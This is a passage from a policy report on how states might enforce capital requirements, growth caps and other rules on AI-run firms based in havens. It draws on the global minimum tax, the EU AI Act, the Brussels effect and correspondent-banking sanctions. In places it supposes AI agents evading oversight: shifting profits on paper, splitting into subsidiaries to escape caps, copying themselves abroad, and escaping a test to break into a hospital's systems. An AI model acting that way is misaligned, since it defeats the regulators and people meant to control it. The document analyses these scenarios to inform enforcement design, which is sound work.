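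According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. In principle, any country can qualify if it has a headline company tax of at least 20 per cent and a domestic minimum tax of 15 per cent, and taxes its companies' foreign profits broadly enough that there is no serious risk of the companies paying less than 15 per cent overall. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that only the American system had qualified when the package came out.

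A test of a group's overall tax rate is much weaker than the country-by-country test that other groups face. Suppose a group has 80 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent, and another 80 million in a country that taxes it at 25 per cent. Its average rate is 15 per cent. The ordinary minimum tax applies to each country separately, so it would charge a top-up on the haven profits, but the group would pass a test based on its average rate. The package requires safeguards against some offsetting of this kind, mainly for passive income such as certain interest and royalties.

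Other governments tried to limit the damage. A country that charges a domestic top-up has to apply it equally to American and other groups, or the tax loses its recognised status. Without that condition, a haven could have attracted American companies by exempting only them. In September 2026 the negotiators also confirmed that a tax generally won't count if a country levies it only on companies that another state's minimum tax would reach, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). They have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and look for groups that have restructured to exploit it or moved profits to havens without a domestic top-up.

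The law is still unsettled in places. In September, Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group continue its challenge to the country's minimum tax backstop because the rule may still affect the Belgian subsidiaries of American companies (Pinner, 2026, *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*).

The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, calls the system under the deal "fragmented and flawed" but prefers it to abandoning the minimum tax or facing the punitive taxes and trade measures that Washington had threatened. Armitage and Perez say American tax policy seems to aim more at protecting the competitiveness of American multinationals than at stricter enforcement.

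A rule that can work without a small haven's consent may still need the consent of a large state that wants to protect its companies. Neither a court ruling nor a company structure had defeated the backstop. Other states could still have taxed American groups' local subsidiaries, but the United States could make that expensive for them. Liechtenstein, which had no such leverage, adopted the tax.

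### Paper moves and AI-run firms

An AI-run firm could shift profits much as a software company does. It could assign its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and pay it royalties to use the model, and nobody outside the group would know what the model was worth. It could also re-register the operating company without moving any chips, by one of the routes LoPucki describes.

A rule modeled on the minimum tax could make such moves less useful. Suppose the strict states agree that an AI-run firm must hold 500,000 euros of capital. If the firm's haven requires only 100,000, each strict state where it does business could demand proof of the other 400,000 before letting it operate there. The firm would then gain nothing in those states from the haven's lower requirement. The haven might raise its own standard, though its incentive would be weaker than Liechtenstein's, because a capital requirement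 doesn't bring in revenue.

Copying the tax rules exactly would leave gaps. The backstop divides tax according to employees and physical assets, and collects it from companies within each state. If an AI-run firm served French customers through a website, employed nobody and rented all its chips abroad, France would have no company to tax and no share to claim. A version for AI agents would have to count customers or transactions instead. The threshold of 750 million euros in revenue would also exempt almost every new firm, including small ones that could do great harm. Lowering it would help only if the authorities could tell which firms belong together. The companies with no human owner that Bayern describes might have no common parent by which the authorities could connect them.

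The minimum tax may also encourage AI firms to move staff and equipment across borders. The January package lets countries offer some tax incentives without triggering a top-up tax. These are capped at 5.5 per cent of a group's payroll in the country or 5.5 per cent of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets there, whichever is greater, so a shell company with neither supports none. Data centres have high depreciation because chips lose value quickly, and one with $1 billion of depreciation a year could support incentives worth $55 million. The state that hosts it also gains real power over the firm, though it may not want to use that power.

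Delay does unusually little harm in taxation. If a company underpays this year, the authorities can bill it five years later with interest, and governments can wait until 2029 to review the American exemption. They can also tolerate substantial leakage, since a treasury that loses 8 per cent of its corporate tax still collects the other 92 per cent. A capital requirement, by contrast, has to be in force before losses happen, because an underfunded agent that has ruined its customers may have nothing left to collect. Later payment also can't undo an injury, or recall an agent that has exceeded a size limit and copied itself to other countries.

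## Market access: making foreign AI firms obey in order to sell

A state can make a foreign firm comply with its rules before the firm's first sale there, whereas a tax bill comes afterward. The European Union now sets such conditions for AI companies, which makes it the best available test of whether strict states can enforce their rules on an AI-run firm by controlling its access to customers.

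### How the AI Act reaches abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that put an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The Act also covers deployers in the EU, meaning people or organisations that use AI for more than private purposes. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

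The rule on output prevents firms from using the simplest way to avoid the Act, which is to put their registration or servers outside the EU. The hypothetical freight broker with a Cayman registration and Malaysian chips would come under the Act as soon as German shippers used its quotes, though it might owe them little more than a notice that they were dealing with AI.

The law is less clear when output reaches Europe without the provider's knowledge. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the law's explanatory preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, whereas the article requires only that it be used there. If a Brazilian firm sells forecasts to a client in São Paulo, and the client forwards them to its Paris office, the article seems to cover the firm, but the preamble suggests that it shouldn't. Courts may use a preamble to interpret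 an EU law but not to override it, so the Act would probably apply to the firm.

Some activities fall outside the Act, including military use and most research and testing before a product goes on sale. Many open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice or have to disclose that they are AI. The output rule refers only to AI systems. A general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, comes under the Act when its provider puts it on the EU market. A developer that never offers its model there therefore seems to owe none of the duties for such models, however large its model is.

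The Act defines providers and deployers as people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. An AI agent with no legal personality can't be a provider or a deployer, so the duties fall on whoever supplies or uses it. The ownerless companies that Bayern describes could be providers, since they are legal persons.

### A representative in Europe

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks the provider's technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

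Requiring a representative solves a small practical problem. Italy's regulator needed American help to notify Clearview of its fine, whereas the AI Office can deal with a representative instead of the provider. The representative must also by law alert the Office to suspected breaches. But Article 54 doesn't make it pay the provider's fines, and a firm that plans to ignore the Act is unlikely to appoint one. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

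### Powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers: request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

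Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. For a smaller firm, the maximum is 15 million, which could easily exceed its yearly profit. But the Commission would have to collect the money, and a firm with no European assets could refuse to pay, as Clearview did.

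An order to leave the market is easier to enforce because it doesn't require access to the firm's property. If the firm ignores it, European authorities can still pressure app stores, cloud resellers and business customers, all of which have something to lose in Europe.

The other main difficulty is inspecting a model that runs on machines abroad. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, is meant to address this by letting the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level of access the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work. In an emergency, it can act on preliminary evidence to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

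These powers go further than a port officer's right to look around a ship. But they depend on the provider's cooperation, because the officials can't enter a data centre in Malaysia to check what the provider has given them. If the provider refuses, the officials can fine it or bar it from the market.

The Commission's capacity is also limited. The AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

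### The first formal requests

In March 2026, before the Commission had these powers, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the summaries of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office.

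One set of requests concerned safety: how providers secure their models, whether outsiders test them, and how providers monitor them after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

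The Office can request information as an early step, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself, then demand changes, and in serious cases restrict the model's sale. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can also file complaints against the developer, so the Office doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it.

Most providers of the most advanced models had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice before the Commission could fine anyone. This is fair evidence that companies that want European customers will accept some rules to keep them, but much weaker evidence about how a company prepared to leave would act. The AI Act also doesn't set capital requirements or cap a company's size, so the EU has yet to test whether market access can enforce the limits that an AI-run firm would have most reason to escape.

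### The Brussels effect

Strict rules in one market can change what firms do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies adopt EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several, and de jure when other governments copy the law. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which put USB-C sockets on all new iPhones, starting with the iPhone 15, after the EU required them on phones sold there.

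If AI firms behaved the same way, a European limit on an agent would hold wherever the agent operated. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought this was likely for parts of the draft AI Act. AI agents meet some of Bradford's five conditions for the de facto effect much better than others.

The European market has to be large enough that foreign firms will accept its rules in order to sell there. An AI agent that sells services to businesses would probably want European customers, since Europe has many rich companies, but one that makes its money by trading may not need any.

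**Capacity to regulate.** Regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and catch violations. The AI Office has strong legal powers but only a few dozen safety staff to apply them to a fast-moving industry.

European rules can change behaviour elsewhere only if they are stricter than the rules there. The EU AI Act is fairly strict on documentation and risk, but its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

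Bradford contrasts consumer markets, which can't move away from a regulator, with capital, which can. A toymaker can move its factory but not the European children who play with its toys, whereas an investor can move money to another financial centre. An agent that serves European households is like the toymaker, while one that manages its own funds is like the investor. Siegmann and Anderljung add that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and customers stop buying it, the European market shrinks and firms have less reason to stay.

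If a firm can cheaply make one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else, it has little reason to follow European rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected splitting some AI products this way to be expensive, because developers might have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of software.

The last condition comes down to simple arithmetic. A firm will sell the European version everywhere if

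cost of maintaining a second version > profit lost elsewhere by following the European rule.

The AI-run firm in the earlier worked example earns 4 million a year outside the strict states. Suppose a separate version for those states would cost it 0.5 million a year. If a labelling rule cut its outside profit by 1 per cent, or 40,000, the firm would label its output everywhere because that would cost less than keeping two versions. But if a growth cap held it to 5 per cent a year when it could otherwise grow at 30 per cent outside the strict states, applying the cap everywhere would cost it 1 million in the first year and 2.35 million in the second. It would therefore put its European business in a separate company that obeys the cap and let the rest grow. If the law counted the whole group's size, splitting wouldn't help, and the firm would have to choose between obeying everywhere and leaving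 the European market.

| European rule | Could a firm obey it only in Europe? | Likely to spread to other markets? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Yes, with a setting for each country | Perhaps |
| Publish a summary of training data | No, because anyone can read it once it is public | Yes |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it | Only with difficulty, if all customers use the same model | Probably |
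| Hold 500,000 euros of capital | Yes, through a European subsidiary | No |
| Limit the growth of the European business | Yes, through a separate company | No |

The "perhaps" for labels is based on Siegmann and Anderljung, who saw a modest chance that companies would keep the labels in other markets because removing them might look dishonest.

The Brussels effect therefore seems more likely to spread rules about how developers make a model than limits on what an agent owns or how large it gets. The effect could also weaken if AI makes it cheaper to write and maintain a second version of the software.

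Siegmann and Anderljung forecast a narrower effect than the phrase "Brussels effect" suggests. They expected the effect to be strongest for high-risk products, which they estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, and especially for medical devices and some systems that manage workers. They thought it less likely where markets are regional, as in credit scoring. Nobody can yet check the main part of this forecast because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

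They also expected some governments to copy the Act, particularly close trading partners of the EU, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. If many governments adopted such rules, there would be fewer havens, but a firm that wanted to avoid the rules would still need only one country without them.

### Why the effect may fail for AI

Lancieri and colleagues expect no general Brussels effect in AI. Apple could use one socket everywhere because no other government cared much about its old charger. But governments care who leads in AI, and many now treat it as a matter of sovereignty or national security. Lancieri and colleagues expect these governments to insist on their own rules even if this makes the products worse or more expensive.

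Lancieri and colleagues add that splitting the market does less harm in AI than in social media. A social network loses much of its value if people in different countries can't reach one another on it, but a person using an AI model is hardly affected if foreigners use a different one. But AI models are expensive to build, which gives companies and governments a reason to share some standards. They therefore expect a fragmented world with occasional cooperation among friendly countries.

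This is convincing where governments make conflicting demands, for example if one requires a model to refuse certain political questions and another forbids such refusals. It is less convincing where one government has a strict rule and the other has none. An American company can test its models to European standards without breaking American law, and it may do so everywhere if a separate European model would be expensive.

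Strict states may still be able to reach firms abroad when the market is fragmented. If Europe makes every AI company that sells there follow its rules, it protects its own customers even if the same companies behave differently in Brazil. The Brussels effect matters more for harms that cross borders and for limits on an agent's total size, because rules that apply only in Europe can't deal with those.

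### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have often delayed or withheld AI products rather than change them worldwide. Google left the EU out of the main launch of its Bard chatbot in May 2023 and released it there two months later, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, blaming a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. European iPhone users got most of the features the following spring.

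Meta withheld models that could process images as well as text from the EU, and complained of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it published the weights of such models in September 2024, its licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. But the licence let Europeans use products that others had built with the models. A foreign firm could therefore sell Europeans a service built on a model that Meta wouldn't license to a European firm.

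Other companies changed their products for Europe. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 and brought it back about four weeks later, with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Lancieri and colleagues report that privacy rules also pushed Meta to offer a subscription in Europe.

All these companies gave up sales or spent money on changes because of European law, which counts against the premise that strict states can't reach foreign firms. But they were large companies with offices and revenue in Europe, and several of the disputes concerned privacy or competition law rather than AI rules. The withheld products also went on sale elsewhere without the changes Europe wanted.

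### Clearview AI

Clearview is a much harder case because European regulators had almost nothing to withhold from it. Besides the Italian and Dutch fines, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and France added 5.2 million the next year because Clearview hadn't obeyed the French order. The five penalties total 95.7 million euros, and by late 2025 no authority had publicly reported collecting any of the money.

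Britain fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. The company appealed, and a tribunal cancelled the fine the following year. By then Clearview sold its service only to government agencies outside Britain and the EU, mainly for law enforcement, and the tribunal concluded that British data protection law didn't cover its work for them.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that the law can cover a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, even if its clients do the monitoring. As a private business, Clearview couldn't rely on the respect that courts owe foreign governments. The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

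The ruling matters for AI agents because it lets Britain apply its rules to a firm that handles data about people in the country, even if the firm has no customers there. But it gave the regulator no new way to collect money from a company with no British assets, and Clearview no longer had any British sales to lose.

American law had more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a court approved another settlement, which promised class members a stake in the company. Clearview made concessions where it had its customers and property, although the harm was much the same in Europe and the United States.

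European authorities may still be able to pressure the people in charge. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors take up the complaint, the managers could find it risky to travel to Europe. An AI-run firm has fewer managers to pressure, and the kind of company Bayern describes might have none.

### DeepSeek in Italy

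Italy had more success against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, because DeepSeek had Italian users. The data protection authority asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

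The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Whoever decided to remove it, the episode suggests how a regulator could block a foreign service without reaching its owner. Apple and Google do a lot of business in Italy, so they have a strong reason to obey an Italian order. Removing an app stops new downloads, but doesn't by itself stop people who already have it or use the website.

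DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so any company with enough chips could run the model and offer it to Italians without sending their data to China. This was a good outcome for protecting personal data, but blocking DeepSeek's app would have done very little to keep a dangerous model out of the country.

Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that the chatbot's answers could include made-up facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. A company that says a country's law doesn't apply to it may still make concessions if it wants users there.

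### Certifying states instead of firms

Strict states could also put pressure on the host state. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies.

1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI and sets up the organisation.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws meet the standards and whether the country enforces them.
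3. Certified states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that used such AI somewhere in their supply chain.
4. They may also ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, borrows from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. It suggests that the regime might begin with a few major players, whose trade rules would then give other countries a reason to join.

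The owner of a banned agent couldn't get round such a scheme by starting a copy under a new company name, because the whole country would be uncertified. Certified states could also use the scheme to enforce a limit on size, by denying the haven access to their markets unless it imposed the limit itself. Every AI business in an uncertified haven would lose access, including well-run ones, which would then have a reason to lobby for certification or leave.

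States might not carry out threats to ban trade, because bans also hurt the countries that impose them. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes two versions of certification. In the basic version, members choose whether to restrict trade. In the stronger one, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, so members enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

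The scheme looks promising against a small haven. A country that sells most of its exports to certified states would risk far more than it could earn by hosting a few AI-run firms. Few small countries make their own advanced chips, so a ban on exporting chips to them would hurt too.

Trade restrictions would put less pressure on a large state that refused. The United States and China both have huge home markets, so each could lose a good deal of foreign trade and still support a large AI industry. Certified states would also lose American software or Chinese manufactured goods that they couldn't quickly replace. A ban on chip exports would do little to a country that designs or makes the chips. The large state could also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do before it won its exemption from the global minimum tax.

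Harack's stronger version worsens this problem in one respect. If the United States stayed out, Canada could join only by passing laws that restrict its largest trading partner, so it might well stay out too. Small havens could then trade with the American bloc and ignore the certified one, and AI-run firms would have a large, rich country to move to.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. As more businesses use AI, almost every product will involve it somewhere in the supply chain, and a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model. The members could limit the ban to AI services and products that contain AI, which would be easier to check but would put less pressure on non-members.

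The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a large state could shelter a favoured project by giving it a military owner.

### Agents without customers to lose

Market access works through sales, so it is weakest against agents that sell indirectly or not at all. Suppose a Portuguese consultancy buys market research from an unlicensed agent abroad and resells it under its own name. The AI Act covers both the consultancy, which Portugal can easily fine, and the agent's owner, because the agent's output is used in the Union. But someone has to notice that an agent did the research, and plain text doesn't show where it came from. A provider that ignores the rest of the Act is also unlikely to add the machine-readable marks it requires. If the reseller is abroad too, the European buyer may not know that an AI agent was involved.

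An agent that trades with its own money has no customers that a state could bar it from serving. A strict state can require exchanges and brokers on its territory to turn away unlicensed agents, but the agent can trade elsewhere. For example, it can buy shares in European companies through a foreign market and profit from them without European approval.

Some agents could do harm in a country without selling anything there. Clearview copied photographs of people who had never heard of it, and an agent that stole passwords or imitated people's voices wouldn't need its victims as customers either. Blocking the agent's website would be useless, since the victims never visited it.

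The Act's exemption for testing leaves another gap, because a developer abroad that is still testing an agent has not sold it in Europe. If the agent escaped from the test and broke into a German hospital's computers, German prosecutors could investigate the crime, but the AI Office would have no product to order off the market.

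## Correspondent banking and payments as a means of enforcement

A strict state cannot block the sales of an agent that sells nothing there, but the agent still has to pay for chips and electricity. If it pays in dollars, the money usually passes through a bank in the United States, where the authorities can stop it. American governments have used this power against foreign banks, gambling sites and a cryptocurrency exchange. Those cases are a good test of the premise that strict states cannot reach those who move abroad.

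### One payment through New York

A correspondent bank holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them in its own currency. Almost any bank that wants to send dollars abroad needs such an account, because dollars ultimately settle on the books of American banks, according to Enterprise's *How correspondent banking works* (2026).

Take an AI-run firm that banks in a haven and owes $200,000 to a data centre in Malaysia.

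1. The firm tells its haven bank to pay. The bank deducts $200,000 from the firm's account and sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York.
2. The New York bank's software compares the names in the instruction with sanctions lists. If nothing matches, the bank deducts $200,000 from the haven bank's account.
3. It passes the money to a second New York bank, where the data centre's Malaysian bank has an account.
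4. The second bank credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the data centre.

The United States can interrupt this payment by acting against any of the four parties below, two of which are outside its territory and have no American customers.

| Party | What the United States can do | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Put it on a sanctions list | The New York bank freezes the money |
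| The haven bank | Ban American banks from holding its accounts | It has no direct way to send dollars |
| The Malaysian bank | Threaten to cut it off for helping the firm | It refuses the money |
| The New York bank | Fine it for weak controls | It turns away doubtful business in advance |

American banks do most of this policing themselves because failing to do it is expensive. In October 2026 three federal agencies fined Bank of America more than $1.21 billion for violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions law, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). But the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars by checking too little, so even large banks can be tempted to neglect these checks.

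### Section 311 and secondary sanctions

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the US Treasury declare a foreign bank, a whole country, a type of account or a class of transactions to be "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury needs "reasonable grounds", not a conviction. It can then impose any of five measures on American banks. Four make them collect or report more information, and the fifth bans or restricts correspondent accounts.

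A sanctions listing immediately blocks the target's property. A section 311 ban, by contrast, begins as a proposal, and American banks don't have to comply until the Treasury has taken comments and issued a final rule, as National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* explains. Prudent banks comply before the rule is final.

In August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a ban on the five branches of Egypt's Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates. It had identified 103 suspected front companies for Iran, which moved about $1.8 billion through the branches in two and a half years. The branches had access to dollars through three correspondent accounts at American banks. If those accounts were closed, the branches could still send payments through another foreign bank's American account. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE*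 (2026) would therefore also require American banks to warn foreign banks serving the branches. A foreign bank that let the branches use its American account could lose the account.

A proposal alone can cause a bank to fail. When FinCEN proposed the same measure against the Latvian bank ABLV in 2018, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail ten days later. The Swiss bank MBaer went into liquidation soon after FinCEN made a proposal against it in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026), though the timing alone doesn't prove that the proposal caused the liquidation. Banque Misr was in less danger because the branches held under 5 per cent of its assets.

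The host state may also start enforcing. In December 2026 FinCEN proposed a ban on the Emirati branches of a Pakistani bank, United Bank Limited. The Emirates' central bank had examined the transactions in question over the previous weeks. It found violations and told the bank to take legal action against the employees involved, according to Khaleej Times' *UBL's UAE branches to stay open* (2026). The Emirates had authority over those employees that the United States lacked.

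Ordinary sanctions bind Americans and anyone whose payment passes through the United States. Secondary sanctions also reach business with no American connection. Under them, a foreign bank that deals with a listed party in any currency may lose its own access to the American market.

In July 2012, the Treasury cut off two banks for serving Iranian banks. Elaf Islamic Bank, in Iraq, reduced its Iranian business, and the Treasury restored its access within a year. But China's Bank of Kunlun kept serving Iranian banks and became a main channel for trade between China and Iran. Kunlun had little dollar business to protect and the backing of a powerful government.

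### Banco Delta Asia

The best-known use of section 311 was against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-controlled bank in Macau. In September 2005 the Treasury declared it a primary money laundering concern and proposed to bar it from American correspondent accounts. The bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* accuses senior staff of accepting large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars and agreeing to put them into circulation.

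Customers withdrew $133 million of Banco Delta Asia's $390 million in deposits within six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea*. Macau's government took control of the bank and froze 50 North Korean accounts, which held $24 million according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. The United States could not have frozen that money itself because it was in Macau, and the U.S. Treasury later stressed that it was up to Macau's authorities to decide what happened to it.

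The frozen sum was small even for North Korea. Banks elsewhere did more damage when they began to drop North Korean customers, although no rule required them to. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said that banks "go way beyond what they're required to do" (The Washington Times, 2007).

Their caution made commercial sense. A bank might earn $1 million a year from North Korean customers and $500 million from business that depends on dollars. If serving those customers creates more than a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing its dollar business, it should drop them. The Treasury therefore only had to convince banks that there was a small chance of punishment.

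US officials then struggled to reverse this caution among banks. North Korea had refused to attend talks on its nuclear weapons for more than a year because of the freeze, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In March 2007 the United States agreed to release the money to get a deal, but kept its ban on Banco Delta Asia. Banks were afraid to transfer the money even after this agreement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia*. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed it to Russia's central bank, which sent it on to a Russian commercial bank.

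The United States lifted the ban in August 2020, after a long legal fight with the bank (NK News, *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*). The case is strong evidence that a state can reach money in a foreign bank through New York, but much weaker evidence that doing so changes the owner's behavior.

### The price of a bad reputation

A country can lose business when an international body criticises its laws. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their controls. Listing carries no official sanctions, but U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) finds that it has pushed countries to make successful reforms.

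Estimates of how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found an average fall of 7.6 per cent of GDP, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP.

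The lower range is probably the safer guide. Countries with weak controls often have other troubles that put investors off, and the newer study tries to separate their effect from that of the listing by looking at what happens immediately around the announcement. For a haven with a GDP of $10 billion, the lower range means losing $33 million to $65 million of inflows in a quarter. Hosting 1,000 AI-run firms that each paid $5,000 a year in fees would bring in $5 million a year. Inflows aren't the same as income, but the haven would have good reason to give up the firms if hosting them put it on the list. At present, hosting them wouldn't do so, because the list concerns money laundering and related crimes, not the size or capital of AI firms.

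As a side effect, banks sometimes stop serving a small country altogether. Checking customers there may cost as much as in a large country, but the business earns much less. Enterprise reports that cross-border correspondent relationships have fallen by roughly a fifth in a decade, with fines and enforcement a leading reason. In Belize, only two of nine banks still had full correspondent services in the spring of 2016.

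Losing correspondent accounts hurts importers and families who receive remittances, most of whom have nothing to do with crime. It also weakens the threat of closing accounts, which works only while a country's banks still have accounts to lose. A haven that correspondent banks have already left might welcome AI-run firms that pay in some other way.

### Offshore gambling

An AI-run firm might make nearly the same move as the online gambling companies that, from the mid-1990s, took licences in places such as Antigua and Gibraltar and accepted bets from Americans. American prosecutors could charge only the owners who came within their reach.

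In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbids gambling businesses to accept most payments for bets that are already illegal. The act also told regulators to make banks and card companies block those payments. PartyGaming, a company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. It stopped taking their bets, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In 2009 it agreed to pay American prosecutors $105 million.

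PokerStars, on the Isle of Man, kept its American players. In 2011 prosecutors accused it and two rivals of disguising payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. The prosecutors seized bank accounts and web addresses. The next year PokerStars agreed to pay $731 million, part of it to refund players of a failed rival, without admitting wrongdoing. It returned to the United States in 2016 under new owners, with a New Jersey licence.

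The law worked well against companies that had shareholders and bank accounts to protect, although PokerStars earned money from Americans for more than four years after the law passed. Other offshore sites still take American bets, many of them in cryptocurrency.

Antigua challenged American gambling laws at the World Trade Organization. In 2005 its appeal judges found that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. The United States could restrict those services to protect public morals, but it had not shown that its rules on horse-race betting treated foreign and American firms alike. It didn't change its laws to comply. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by ignoring American copyrights and other intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it had wanted. Antigua didn't retaliate and kept asking for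 a settlement.

Antigua won its legal case against the United States but gained almost nothing, because it was too small to hurt the US. A host state the size of China could make the same kind of payment ban much more costly for the United States.

### Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance went further than the gambling companies by claiming to have no headquarters. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017. It moved to Japan when China banned such exchanges, then announced a move to Malta after Japan's regulator issued a warning. In 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never licensed the company. Binance used companies registered in the Cayman Islands and elsewhere while its staff worked around the world.

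Binance still had American customers, including large traders whose business it tried hard to keep. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering, licensing and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely and let outside monitors check its conduct. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He resigned and served four months in prison.

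Much of the pressure then eased. The US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a separate lawsuit in May 2025, and President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. In December, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone licensed Binance's global platform. This gave the company a regulated base, which it had long said it didn't need.

Authorities could still penalize Binance even though it had no headquarters, because it had customers, an owner and a need to deal with ordinary banks. But the settlement came six years after Binance was founded, too late for a fine to enforce a cap on its growth. It was already the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and it remained the largest afterwards.

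### Would it work on AI agents?

A bank can refuse a payment only if it can tell whom the payment is for. Under the Banque Misr proposal, American banks would screen for transfers that name the branches or refer to them in some other detectable way. But nothing in a payment to an AI-run firm called, say, Harbour Logistics Ltd would show that software ran the firm.

FinCEN has the same trouble with human criminals. It rejected milder measures against Banque Misr partly because they would have required American banks to collect the names behind each payment, and Iran's front companies are set up to give false names.

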